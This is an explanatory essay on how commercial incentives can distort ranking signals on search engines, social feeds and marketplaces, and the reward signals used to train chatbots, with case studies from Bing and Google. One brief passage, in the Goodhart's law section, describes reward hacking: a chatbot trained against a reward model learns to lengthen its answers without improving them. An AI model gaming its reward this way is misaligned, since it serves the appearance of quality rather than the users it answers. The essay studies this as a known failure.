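# Commercial distortion of ranking signals and AI reward signals

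## How ranking and reward signals work, and how commerce can distort them

Search engines, social feeds and online marketplaces hold far more items than anyone could look through, so they compute a score for each item and show the highest-scoring ones first. Chatbot developers also use a computed score during training, when an algorithm adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. Both scores are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of user welfare, which nobody can measure directly for every user and every item. User welfare here means what is good for users according to their own considered judgement or measured outcomes, rather than what they click.

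The firms that set these scores also earn money from what users do next. A commercial distortion is a change in a signal that both helps the operator, or someone paying it, earn money and makes the signal a worse guide to user welfare. Both conditions are necessary, so a shop that earns more because it shows people better products has not distorted the signal.

### How a feed scores its items

A ranking signal is any input to the score. On social feeds the main ones are predictions of engagement, the recorded actions of users such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits. Facebook (2021), in *How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm*, laid out the arithmetic. For each post, models estimate the probability Y that this particular viewer will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight w and adds up the results:

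V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

A lightweight model first cuts the candidates to about 500, the main pass sorts those by V, and a last pass varies the types of content.

Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 2, and is ranking three posts for one user. A friend's holiday photographs have a 30% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment, so they score 0.30 × 1 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.34. A provocative question about a local dispute has chances of 10% and 8%, so it scores 0.26. A video that links to a shop and has a misleading headline has chances of 26% and 6%, which would give it 0.38, but the platform halves its score to 0.19 because of the headline. Such a deliberate reduction is called a penalty, or demotion.

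The platform could make any one of three changes to the starting score. It could raise the weight on comments from 2 to 10. It could add the number of cents it expects to earn from showing each item to that item's sum, for example 0 for the photographs, 0.1 for the question and 0.4 for the video, before halving the video's total. Or it could drop the penalty.

| Post | Starting score | Comment weight 10 | Revenue term added | Penalty removed |
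|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photographs | 0.34 (1st) | 0.50 (2nd) | 0.34 (3rd) | 0.34 (2nd) |
| Provocative question | 0.26 (2nd) | 0.90 (1st) | 0.36 (2nd) | 0.26 (3rd) |
| Misleading video | 0.19 (3rd) | 0.43 (3rd) | 0.39 (1st) | 0.38 (1st) |

The predictions about what the user will do are identical in every column. Only the platform's own choices differ.

Some penalties subtract a fixed amount from the score instead of multiplying it. If the platform took 0.15 off the video's score, the video would still start in last place, at 0.23. But with the heavier comment weight, it would score 0.71 and come second. A fixed subtraction has less effect as the weights grow, so a platform can weaken a penalty without meaning to.

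It is hard to predict from the size of a ranking penalty how much it will shrink a post's audience. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, simulated a post spreading through a network for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. Cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% hardly changed its reach, but cutting it by 20% reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures are specific to his simplified model, but a similar sudden drop is a real possibility wherever posts spread from person to person.

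Ranking weights can be very unequal. Twitter published its formula in March 2023, and the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* relays a reading in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code that X (formerly Twitter) released in 2026, gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that the viewer will take that action. If the probability of a report is one in 10,000, the report term lowers the post's score by 0.023, about as much as a five-percentage-point drop in the chance of a like. People often misread such weights as exchange rates between actions that have already happened, and some users wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

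Shopping sites use the same machinery with purchases added. *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a search score that combines predicted clicks, basket additions and purchases with a measure of how well the product matches the query. The weights sum to one, so whatever weight the engineers give to behaviour they take from relevance. *SurvEval* (2026) likewise predicts each kind of engagement separately and then takes a weighted sum. The Chinese marketplace Taobao multiplies. In one setting that the *MARS Technical Report* (2026) gives, the ranking score is

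(click probability)^1.13 × (purchase probability)^1.00 × (price)^0.10

With those exponents, an item that costs twice as much as another, and is otherwise equal, scores about 7% higher.

### How developers train a chatbot on a reward

A chatbot starts as a language model trained to predict the next piece of text. This training makes it fluent, but a fluent continuation of a question may not be a helpful answer. To make the answers more helpful, developers need a reward signal, which is a score for the model's outputs that further training tries to increase. However, nobody knows how to write a formula for helpfulness.

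Developers ask raters to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. They collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them by giving each answer a score. In the usual setup, the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A difference of 1 means about 73%, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. Developers then train the chatbot with reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm slightly changes the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what the raters saw.

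This procedure can fail in two ways. Raters may approve of an answer that doesn't help the user. And after the raters finish comparing answers, the chatbot trains against a prediction of their approval, which may be wrong for kinds of answers they never compared.

A reward can also come from behaviour, without raters. Taobao trains a small language model to choose the settings of its ranking system for each shopper, including the exponents in the formula above. The model proposes eight configurations for a request, a reward model scores the product list each would produce, and training favours the configurations that beat the group's average. The reward combines predicted clicks, purchases and sales value (what shoppers spend, not what Taobao keeps). According to the *MARS Technical Report*, the system raised sales value by as much as 7.34% in two-week live tests. Because the reward signal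 sets the weights of the ranking score, an error in the reward passes into the ranking score.

### Goodhart's law

Any proxy is likely to become less accurate when people rely on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

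Regressional Goodhart is the type that affects every imperfect measure. If the measure equals the goal plus some noise, choosing the highest values also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest candidates will not be the best players. In a feed ranked by predicted engagement, the model has probably overestimated the top post's engagement.

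Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so the link between measured speed and damage breaks down in the storms that matter most.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes the measure without advancing the goal. For example, a teacher who alters test scores raises them without improving what students learn. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which fitted formulas to how reward models fail under optimization pressure, gives an example that doesn't depend on dishonesty. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Training against that model then produces longer answers that are no better.

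Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often the measure is wildly wrong. If enormous errors are rare enough, as with the bell-shaped noise in the simplest case that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, choosing a higher value of the measure still tends to bring more of the goal, though less than the measure indicates. If enormous errors are common, items with such errors fill much of the top of the ranking,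 and pushing the measure further can work against the goal. Over-optimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the thing it stands for stops improving (the weak form) or gets worse (the strong form).

### Four routes from revenue to the signal

Money can reach a signal by several routes, and each leaves its own kind of evidence.

Revenue may enter the score directly, as in the third column of scores in the table. Taobao's price exponent comes close, since price feeds into sales value, and Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The formula shows whether such a term exists, provided that someone publishes it or a court obtains it with the weights filled in, but not how much the term matters. As Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, doubling a post's score doesn't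 necessarily double its audience. Twitter could learn the effect only from an A/B test, which shows randomly chosen users a changed version and compares their behaviour with that of the rest. Finding out whether the term harms users would also take data on returns, complaints or satisfaction, since a more expensive product may simply be better.

Commerce can also shape a ranking that has no revenue term, if the operator has chosen a metric that tracks revenue. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that this is normal on social media, where companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure the attention they sell to advertisers. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that feeds ranked by engagement keep more users in the long run than unranked feeds do, and that executives would give up a good deal of engagement for a small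 gain in retention. It also reports that engagement is negatively related to quality, and that platforms have raised retention further by adding predictions of quality to the score. So a score that includes quality is sometimes better for business than one based on engagement alone.

Operators may also have chosen engagement for an innocent reason. They can observe it at once for every post, whereas no one has a good way to trace a single ranking decision to a user's long-term satisfaction. Facebook says it surveys people about which interactions they find meaningful or worth their time, and weights its predictions accordingly. Such surveys record stated preference, which is what users say they value when asked. To show that revenue drove the choice of metric, one would want records from the time of the decision showing which alternatives were considered, what was learned about users from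 the tests, and which argument won.

A penalty can also reduce the operator's revenue, which gives the operator a reason to withhold or reverse it. A reversal is the withdrawal or weakening of a penalty, for one site or for all. The timing of a reversal proves little, even after a bad quarter, because an operator may also reverse a penalty when it has hit an innocent site, when classifiers improve, or when a penalised site has fixed the problem. Stronger evidence would be a test that measured the revenue lost to the penalty, together with a record of the operator citing that loss in its decision. Public explanations are weak evidence either way. Cunningham observes that platforms dislike appearing to judge sensitive content, so they prefer to justify their actions by citing retention or user preference.

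Finally, outsiders can game the signal for profit even when the operator does nothing or tries to stop them. Narayanan's example is advertisements showing earwax or toenail fungus. Almost nobody clicks on any given advertisement, so a picture that draws one viewer in a thousand out of morbid curiosity counts as a success, and the disgust of the other 999 goes unrecorded. Advertisers have learned to exploit this. Evidence of such gaming would be a change in outsiders' behaviour once they learn what the signal rewards. The operator is more responsible if it knew about the gaming, kept the income from it and could easily have stopped it.

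### Why a bad outcome does not prove a motive

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that has no commercial motive and aims only to make users happy. Because the platform judges their happiness by what they do, it can still keep them there for hours they regret, like a host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and keeps refilling it for a guest who would rather stop. So the fact that a platform profits from hours its users regret doesn't by itself show that profit explains the design.

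In the model, a user goes through a stream of items. After each item, with probability q, the user would on reflection still benefit from more. With probability p, the item triggers an impulsive response, and the user continues to the next item whether or not they would benefit. Each item takes one unit of time that the user could have spent elsewhere. Suppose q is 0.9, so that the average visit contains ten valuable items, and each of these is worth 1.5 units. If p is 0.5, impulse adds one item on average, so the visit lasts 11 items and leaves the user 15 − 11 = 4 units better off. If the platform shifts towards more compulsive content and p rises to 0.8, the average visit grows to 14 items and the benefit shrinks to 1 unit. The change would look like a success in an A/B test that counted items. At p = 0.9, the average visit would last 19 items and leave the user 4 units worse off, and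 a user who foresaw this would stop visiting.

The model shows what could happen without a profit motive, but it doesn't show that any operator lacked one, and according to the paper, profit may still be a large part of the problem. Regret, clickbait and long sessions can occur with or without a profit motive, so evidence of motive has to come from the results of the operator's own tests on users, what the people who decided wrote to each other, and what they did once they knew. The motive is documented if such records give revenue as the reason, but only suspected if an outsider can show no more than that the change was profitable and that users fared worse.

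## 1998 to 2015: advertising in search, and experiments where worse results earned more

Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, described their prototype search engine, Google, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). In a short appendix on advertising, they predicted that search engines funded by adverts would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

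Brin and Page took their first example from their own engine, Google, which relied heavily on PageRank. PageRank gives a page a high score when many other pages, especially high-scoring ones, link to it. For the query "cellular phone", Google's top result was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. They thought a company selling adverts for mobile phones would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

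In their second example, a major search engine did not return an airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive advert tied to that search, which it wouldn't have needed with a better search engine. More generally, the better the results are, the fewer adverts people need to find what they want. Brin and Page allowed that this has a limit, since some advertisers will always pay to win customers from a rival or to promote something new.

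The airline case is weak evidence of a motive. Search engines at the time missed many obvious pages even when no one had paid them to, and Brin and Page complain in the same paper that a popular one returned a joke of the day for "Bill Clinton". They also had no access to the other company's records, and they had their own engine to promote. But the incentive they described doesn't depend on whether the other company acted on it.

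Brin and Page, who made Google a company later in 1998, worried most about hidden bias in search results. The search engine OpenText had reportedly sold the top positions for particular queries, and the uproar contributed to its failure. Brin and Page expected the market to tolerate subtler bias, such as slightly raising the scores of friendly companies and lowering those of competitors. They concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and run by academics.

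### Selling positions, and labelling them

In 1998, the American entrepreneur Bill Gross launched GoTo.com, a search engine that sold positions in its results. Advertisers bid on a search term, GoTo listed them from highest bid to lowest, and each advertiser paid its bid whenever someone clicked its listing. GoTo printed the bids beside the listings, so users could see why they appeared in that order.

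This arrangement makes some sense for users too, because an advertiser that pays for every click loses money on people who don't want what it sells. But a bid reflects what a customer is worth to the seller, and a seller that overcharges can afford to bid more.

Other search engines also carried paid listings, often with vaguer labels. In 2001 Commercial Alert, a consumer group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that several search engines were deceiving users. In June 2002 the FTC's staff did not recommend formal action, but they wrote to search companies asking them to distinguish paid results clearly and conspicuously from unpaid ones. They also asked the companies to explain paid inclusion, where a site pays to be in the index without buying a particular position. These requests were guidance and did not create a new rule. In 2013 the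 staff wrote again because the features that set adverts apart from ordinary results had become less noticeable.

Google began selling adverts in 2000. It labelled them and kept them apart from the ordinary results, and in 2004 its founders told prospective shareholders that it didn't accept payment for those results. (OpenAI later made a similar promise about adverts and answers in ChatGPT.) From 2002 Google ranked adverts by the bid multiplied by how often users clicked. Suppose one florist bids 50 cents a click and 2% of the people who see its advert click on it, while another bids 40 cents and 4% click. The first advert earns 1 cent per showing and the second earns 1.6 cents, so Google would rank the second one higher.

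Separating adverts from results stops advertisers from buying a better score in the ordinary results, but it doesn't remove the incentive in the airline example. An operator that sells adverts next to its results may earn more when the results are poor, because people turn to the adverts instead. Labelling the adverts doesn't solve this either, since the results can get worse even when every advert is clearly labelled.

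### When steering users pays

Whether an operator gains from making things harder to find depends on how many users it loses. In *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (2011), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Bruno Jullien analysed this choice for an intermediary that connects shoppers with shops. They use "search diversion" to mean getting people to search more than they would like, as a supermarket does when it puts the milk at the back.

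A simplified version shows the main trade-off. Suppose that every shopper on a website wants shop A. The site earns *a* from each visit to shop A and *b* from each visit to shop B. It can send everyone straight to A, or it can send a share *s* of them to B first, after which they carry on to A. The site then earns *a* + *sb* per shopper. But fewer shoppers come to a site that wastes their time, so the number of shoppers, N, falls as *s* rises. Steering pays if

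N(s) × (a + sb) > N(0) × a

When both shops pay the site 10 cents per visit, the site earns $100 from 1,000 shoppers without steering. If it sends a fifth of them to shop B before shop A, it earns 12 cents per shopper, so it comes out ahead as long as it loses less than a sixth of its shoppers. If 100 leave, it earns 900 × 12 cents, or $108. But if shop B pays only 4 cents per visit, the site earns 10.8 cents per shopper. After losing the same 100 shoppers, it earns $97.20, less than the $100 it earned without steering.

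Steering is more attractive to an intermediary when the shop that people weren't looking for is the more lucrative one. Hagiu and Jullien derive this result for a popular shop and a lesser-known one in *Designing a Two-Sided Platform*, an earlier version of the work. They identify a second motive for steering, which is to influence the prices that shops charge by changing which shoppers reach them.

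In this version, N(s) is the number of shoppers who come once they know how the site treats them. Until shoppers notice the steering, N doesn't change, and any amount of steering looks profitable. A two-week experiment may cover only this early period.

### The Bing bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that a bug in an A/B test on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave one group of users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%.

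These were close to the numbers Bing's management cared about most. Bing's top long-term goals included query share (its share of all searches) and revenue per search, and Microsoft gave many projects incentives to raise them. The Microsoft researchers wrote that if short experiments were a good guide to those goals, "we would intentionally degrade quality to raise query share and revenue".

They explain that when the ordinary results are bad, people have to search again, which adds queries. The adverts also become more relevant by comparison, so people click on them more. Revenue per user is queries per user times revenue per query. If queries per user rose by exactly 10% and revenue per user by exactly 30%, then each query brought in about 18% more (1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18), on top of the gain from extra queries.

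The bug exposed a problem with how to choose the winner of an A/B test. Experimenters agree in advance on a metric, called the overall evaluation criterion, which can be a single measure or a weighted combination. When Microsoft tested six designs for a house-hunting box on its property site, the criterion was average revenue per user, and the winning design raised revenue by almost 10%. By the same criterion, the bug would have counted as a major success on a search engine.

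To find a better one, Kohavi and colleagues broke a month's queries into three parts:

distinct queries = users × (sessions ÷ users) × (distinct queries ÷ sessions)

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. "Distinct" means that a query repeated by the same person within 30 minutes counts once. The table applies the formula to invented numbers, in which the poor results immediately increase queries by 10% and then gradually drive people away.

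| | Users | Sessions per user | Distinct queries per session | Distinct queries in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Poor results, at first | 1,000 | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| Poor results, after users lose confidence | 1,000 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 18,700 |
| Poor results, after some users also leave for good | 950 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 17,765 |

Experimenters can't judge a version by its number of users, because they set that number when they divide people between the two versions. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a rise may mean that people are struggling and a fall may mean that they have given up. The team wanted this number to fall only if users were still completing their tasks, but task completion is hard to observe.

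Bing made sessions per user a key part of its overall evaluation criterion because satisfied people come back more often. It still aimed to raise revenue, but without reducing measures such as sessions per user.

Worse results also aren't automatically bad for business. If the bug raised revenue per session by 30% and the increase lasted, sessions per user would have to fall by about 23% before Bing earned less from each remaining user than it did originally. In the table they fall by 15%, which would leave revenue per user about 10% higher than before. Kohavi and colleagues don't estimate how far sessions would have fallen after the bug. They argue by analogy with a shop that raises its prices, earning more at first and then losing customers to competitors.

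The first half of this argument, that people come back less, has better evidence. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) reports a later experiment in which Microsoft deliberately degraded Bing's results for some users. Those users put more effort into rewording their queries, gradually lost confidence and returned less often. Kohavi and colleagues also describe a bug that gave users what they call a really bad experience, though they don't say whether it was the same bug. The affected groups had not fully recovered three months later.

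How much business an operator loses this way also depends on whether users have somewhere else to go. Bing was competing with a much larger search engine, so it had good reason to fear losing people. A dominant engine might lose fewer of them, which would make extra queries a more tempting target. (Google's managers disagreed about pursuing query growth in 2019.)

Sessions per user has a practical weakness too, because it's a noisy measure. Usually an experiment becomes more precise as it runs, since more people enter it. The width of the confidence interval, the range of effects consistent with the data, is roughly proportional to

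(standard deviation ÷ mean) ÷ √(number of users)

As an experiment runs longer, the gap between heavy and light users in sessions per user widens faster than the average rises. This makes the confidence interval wider, and at Bing it almost cancelled out the benefit of new users over 31 days. The remedy is to put more people into the experiment each day, and halving the interval takes about four times as many. A team could therefore see a clear gain in revenue and no detectable difference in sessions even when the change it was testing had driven some people away.

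Some changes can raise advert revenue without making the product worse. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new layout for the titles of Bing's adverts that raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the US. The jump set off an alarm meant to catch bugs, but Microsoft repeated the experiment several times over a long period and found no significant harm to its main measures of user experience.

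### How Google measured learned blindness to adverts

Researchers at Google studied how adverts change the people who see them. They found that people who keep clicking on bad adverts learn to ignore adverts ("ads blindness"), while people who have good experiences become more inclined to click ("ads sightedness"). An operator that adds weak adverts might therefore gain clicks at first but lose them later.

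Running an ordinary A/B test for longer doesn't isolate this learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the immediate effect of showing different adverts shifts with the seasons and with other changes to the system. These shifts can be larger than the effect of learning, and they found it basically impossible to correct for them statistically, so they changed the design of the experiment instead.

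Google's first method adds a "post-period". For several months, one group sees the normal adverts while another sees, say, more adverts. Then both groups see the same thing. If they still behave differently, the difference must come from what they experienced earlier, and Google used this difference as its measurement. Microsoft had already encountered the same effect as a problem at Bing. After one 47-day experiment, the difference in sessions per user took about three weeks to disappear, which could contaminate the next experiment on the same people.

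A post-period produces no result until the treatment ends, so the team added a second experiment that gave the new treatment to a fresh random group each day. (Google identified people by cookies, small files stored in their browsers, so it was actually sampling browsers.) The fresh group had almost always seen the normal adverts before that day, while the long-term group had seen the new treatment all along. Both groups saw the same thing on any given day, so only their histories differed. If the long-term group clicked on 3.3% of the adverts and the fresh group on 3.0%, the treatment would have taught people to click 10% more.

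Hohnhold and colleagues used this method to follow ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, people's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, close to an exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten reasonably well. Whether willingness rose or fell depended on quality. According to *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), people respond to the relevance of the adverts they have seen or clicked on and the quality of the pages behind them.

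This let the team predict long-term effects from measurements available during a short test and build a new overall evaluation criterion from the predictions. Each example was a separate study that usually lasted about three months, so they had few to learn from and preferred simple models that people could interpret.

Google applied the findings in two places. In 2011 it changed the auction that ranks adverts so that the score included the long-term effect of showing each one, which gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. Suppose the second florist in the earlier example has a website that disappoints people, so they click on fewer adverts in future. If this costs Google 0.8 cents each time it shows the florist's advert, the advert is worth 0.8 cents per showing instead of 1.6, and the first florist's advert moves ahead of it.

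The other application was on smartphones, where learning was especially strong. Google cut adverts in its mobile search by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users' experience and Google's business.

A hypothetical example shows how a short test could have led Google to the wrong decision. Suppose that revenue is proportional to clicks, and that removing the weakest adverts immediately reduces clicks by 10%. People then gradually become 15% more willing to click on the remaining adverts, which eventually leaves revenue 3.5% higher than before. If this learning follows an exponential curve with a time constant of 60 days, willingness to click will have risen by only 3.1% on day 14. Revenue will still be 7.2% down, so anyone who ended the test then would keep the weakest adverts. By day 90, revenue will be 0.5% up.

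Sceptics asked whether the measured learning was just a quirk of browsers that keep their cookies for months. Hohnhold and colleagues replied that such a quirk shouldn't depend on advert quality, but the effects they measured did. They also ran checks in which no effect should appear, and others to confirm that stronger treatments produced larger effects. These are good reasons to believe the learning is real.

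Other companies have since adopted the approach. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) reports that Microsoft used it to detect learning in many experiments. The paper also proposes an alternative that doesn't need the special experimental design, but seasonal changes can more easily distort its results. The music service Pandora found that changing how many adverts it played could have more than twice as much effect after a year as after two months.

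However, most short tests seem to point in the right direction. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered 26 experimenters from online platforms and universities, who largely agreed that an effect rarely changes from positive to negative over time. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months in 95% of 200 tests. The experimenters also suspected that published studies overstate how often reversals happen, because reversals are more interesting. But they said reversals are more common with changes to content quality and very aggressive attempts to make money from games. In those cases, an operator is most likely to be trading its users' experience for income.

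### What the two companies left unmeasured

Both companies replaced a bad proxy with a better one, but neither measured user welfare. Sessions per user measures how often people come back to Bing. People who get a convincing but wrong answer may come back just as often as those who get a right one, and someone whose browser opens Bing by default may return without being satisfied. A person who finds everything in one visit might return less. Kohavi and colleagues also assume that a better experience will increase the total number of users, which their experiments couldn't test.

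Google's study measured people's willingness to click on adverts. This can indicate whether earlier adverts disappointed them, but not whether they bought something they needed, paid too much for it or would have been better served by an ordinary result. Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on users also can't capture the effects on advertisers and publishers. Because the mobile cut helped both Google's business and users, it doesn't show what the company would have done if a change had helped users but hurt its business.

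The model behind Google's new criterion also left out changes to the page's appearance, because the team found people's reactions to these much harder to model. Yet the FTC's staff were worried about appearance in both of their letters. If Google makes the label on an advert fainter, more people may click because they mistake the advert for an ordinary result. As long as the page they land on is good enough, they may never learn to stop clicking on such adverts.

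## 2011 to 2026: Google's penalties on websites and how they are lifted

Google lowers the ranking of websites that it believes are cheating or giving visitors a bad experience, and it does this in two ways. One is the algorithmic penalty, in which software looks for a pattern, such as too many adverts, on all the sites that Google crawls. No employee decides on the individual site, and the owner may learn of the penalty only from a drop in visitors. The penalty ends when the software checks the site again and no longer finds the pattern.

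Google imposes a manual penalty, which it calls a manual action, when an employee reviews a site and decides that it breaks the spam rules. Google notifies the owner through Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. The owner fixes the problem and sends a reconsideration request, and Google lifts the penalty if it accepts the request. Google could easily use this process to favour sites that bring it money, if it wanted to, because a person decides whether and when to lift each penalty.

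### Panda and the page-layout penalty

In February 2011 Google released Panda, an algorithm aimed at "content farms", sites that mass-produced thin articles to match popular searches. Google said the change noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the US. Its engineers told *Wired* that they had asked outside testers questions about sample sites, such as whether they would trust the site with their credit card, and then looked for signals that reproduced the answers. Panda was therefore a proxy for people's stated preferences, at a time when much of the rest of the industry was optimizing for clicks.

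Google announced the next penalty, which concerned adverts, in *Page layout algorithm improvement* (2012), posted on 19 January. It said users had complained that after clicking on a result they had to scroll past "a slew of ads" to find what they wanted. Under the new algorithm, a site could lose rank if the part of a page visible before scrolling, known as "above the fold", held little content or gave a large fraction of its space to adverts. Google said it had no objection to adverts above the fold "to a normal degree", and acknowledged that they help publishers earn money.

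Google didn't say how much advertising near the top of a page was normal. According to Search Engine Land's *The Top Heavy Update*, it offered no official test. Matt Cutts, who ran its web spam team, suggested that owners use a tool showing how much of a page fits on various screens. The algorithm detected adverts using various signals instead of a list of advertising companies. It counted only adverts in fixed positions, so it ignored pop-ups and overlays, although they can hide the content just as well. It could also miss a page with a single download link surrounded by adverts that said "download", as long as the real link was near the top.

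When the software judged a site to be top-heavy, it attached a tag that lowered the ranking of the entire site, including pages with few adverts. Removing the adverts didn't immediately lift the penalty. Google first had to crawl enough of the site to notice the change, which could take several weeks. According to Search Engine Land, the owner then had to wait for the next "push", when Google loaded its new judgements into the ranking system, removing the tag from sites that had changed and adding it to sites newly judged top-heavy.

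That wait may have been much longer than a few weeks. *Google Updates Its Page Layout Algorithm* (Schwartz, 2014) lists three confirmed releases: 19 January 2012, 9 October 2012 and 6 February 2014. If there were no others, a site that cleaned up just after the October release stayed demoted for nearly 16 months. But Google may have run smaller refreshes without announcing them, and it suggested in its own post that sites would recover automatically once re-crawled. The trade news site Search Engine Roundtable (2017) reported that by March 2017 Google was running the algorithm automatically and still considered it important.

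Google said in January 2012 that less than 1% of searches worldwide were affected, and the October release affected 0.7% of searches in English. Google counts a search as affected if a typical user might notice that the results had changed order. These percentages don't measure how many sites lost rank or how many visitors they lost, and a small site could lose most of its income without changing them.

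### Adverts on Google's own pages

The page-layout penalty immediately drew accusations of hypocrisy. Google runs AdSense, which places adverts on other people's websites and shares the income with the owners. On the day Google announced the penalty, the AdSense team emailed Danny Sullivan, who wrote Search Engine Land's article, to encourage him to put more adverts on his personal blog. A picture in the email showed content surrounded by adverts. Search Engine Roundtable reproduced a map that AdSense gave its customers, and complained that it recommended the sort of top-heavy placement Google was now penalising.

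The advice was mixed, since the email also linked to a video that told publishers to consider their users and showed a top-heavy page as something to avoid. Cutts said the penalty applied to pages with AdSense adverts just as it did to others. Google took a share of the income from those pages, so it stood to lose money when they lost visitors. The episode looks more like the result of two departments having different targets than a plan to raise revenue through the ranking.

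Critics had a better case about Google's own results pages. On Sullivan's laptop, a search for trash cans showed three adverts above the results, though he estimated content still filled about half the screen. A reader with a smaller screen sent him a page with four adverts. Google replied within hours that the algorithm evaluates all of a site's pages together, and that it was "vastly more common to have no ads or few ads on a page".

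This is a reasonable account of how the algorithm works, but averaging hides the pages that people were complaining about. Suppose 80 out of 100 searches show no adverts and the other 20, all for things to buy, show four each. The average is 0.8 adverts per page, yet everyone making those 20 searches, which are the ones that earn Google money, has to scroll past four. Still, this double standard concerns page design and doesn't show that Google distorted its ranking signal. None of the critics produced a record of Google choosing the penalty, or exempting itself, for the sake of revenue.

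### Penguin, and the change from demoting to discounting

Google released Penguin in April 2012 to deal with sites that manipulated their rankings, mainly through links. Because PageRank treats a link as a recommendation, site owners had been buying links or planting them on other sites. The first release affected about 3% of searches in English.

Penguin originally demoted sites with bad links, and to recover, the owner had to get rid of the links and wait for a new release. Google released one version in October 2014 and the next in September 2016, so anyone who finished cleaning up shortly after the first waited almost two years. In 2016 Google made Penguin run continuously. Penguin also now generally ignores the bad links and leaves the rest of the site's score alone.

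Suppose a shop's honest links are worth 100 points and its bought links add 40. Under the old system, Penguin might have cut the shop's score from 140 to 60. Under the new one, the score returns to 100. This does much less harm to a shop whose rival planted the bad links to get it penalized, or whose former consultant bought them years ago. But it's a weaker deterrent, because a cheat who gets caught loses only the money spent on the links and the advantage they gave.

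### Did important sites return faster?

Google continued to take manual actions after it introduced Penguin. One of the best known came before Penguin and was against the American department-store chain J.C. Penney. In February 2011 the *New York Times* reported that links planted on many unrelated websites had helped Penney reach the top of Google's results for products ranging from dresses to rugs. Google demoted Penney by hand after the newspaper asked about the links. Within about two hours, Penney fell from first place to 71st for a search for Samsonite carry-on luggage.

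Penney denied authorising the links and fired its search consultants. The newspaper also suggested that Google might have gone easy on Penney because it was a major customer, reportedly spending about $2.5 million a month on search adverts. Cutts emphatically denied that the spending had any influence. He also said that Google had caught the site breaking its rules three times before, which could be evidence of either enforcement or leniency.

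The table gives the length of Penney's penalty and three others that were widely reported at the time.

| Site | Penalty began | Reported offence | Time until return |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.C. Penney | February 2011 | Links planted on unrelated websites | About 90 days |
| Google's page for its Chrome browser | January 2012 | Sponsored blog posts, at least one with a link that counted towards ranking | At least 60 days, a minimum that Google set in advance |
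| Interflora, a British flower-delivery company | February 2013 | Paid newspaper articles containing links, according to outside analysts | 11 days |
| Rap Genius, a song-lyrics start-up | December 2013 | Offering bloggers publicity in exchange for links | 10 days |

These cases don't support the idea that Google lifts penalties fastest for its biggest advertisers. Penney waited the longest, and Rap Genius, a young company without Penney's advertising budget, waited the shortest time.

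The four cases aren't much evidence against it, either. Penney was a repeat offender that a national newspaper had just exposed, so lifting its penalty quickly would have embarrassed Google. Google also had an obvious reason to appear strict with its own Chrome page. And four is a very small sample. Even if a site's importance were unrelated to how quickly it returned, four sites would have a 1 in 24 chance of returning in exact order of importance.

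The bigger problem is that journalists covered these cases because the sites were famous, so the list includes no small florist to compare with Interflora. It also leaves out any site that gave up and never returned. All four sites recovered within about three months, but nobody can say whether that was fast without knowing how long obscure sites waited after similar offences.

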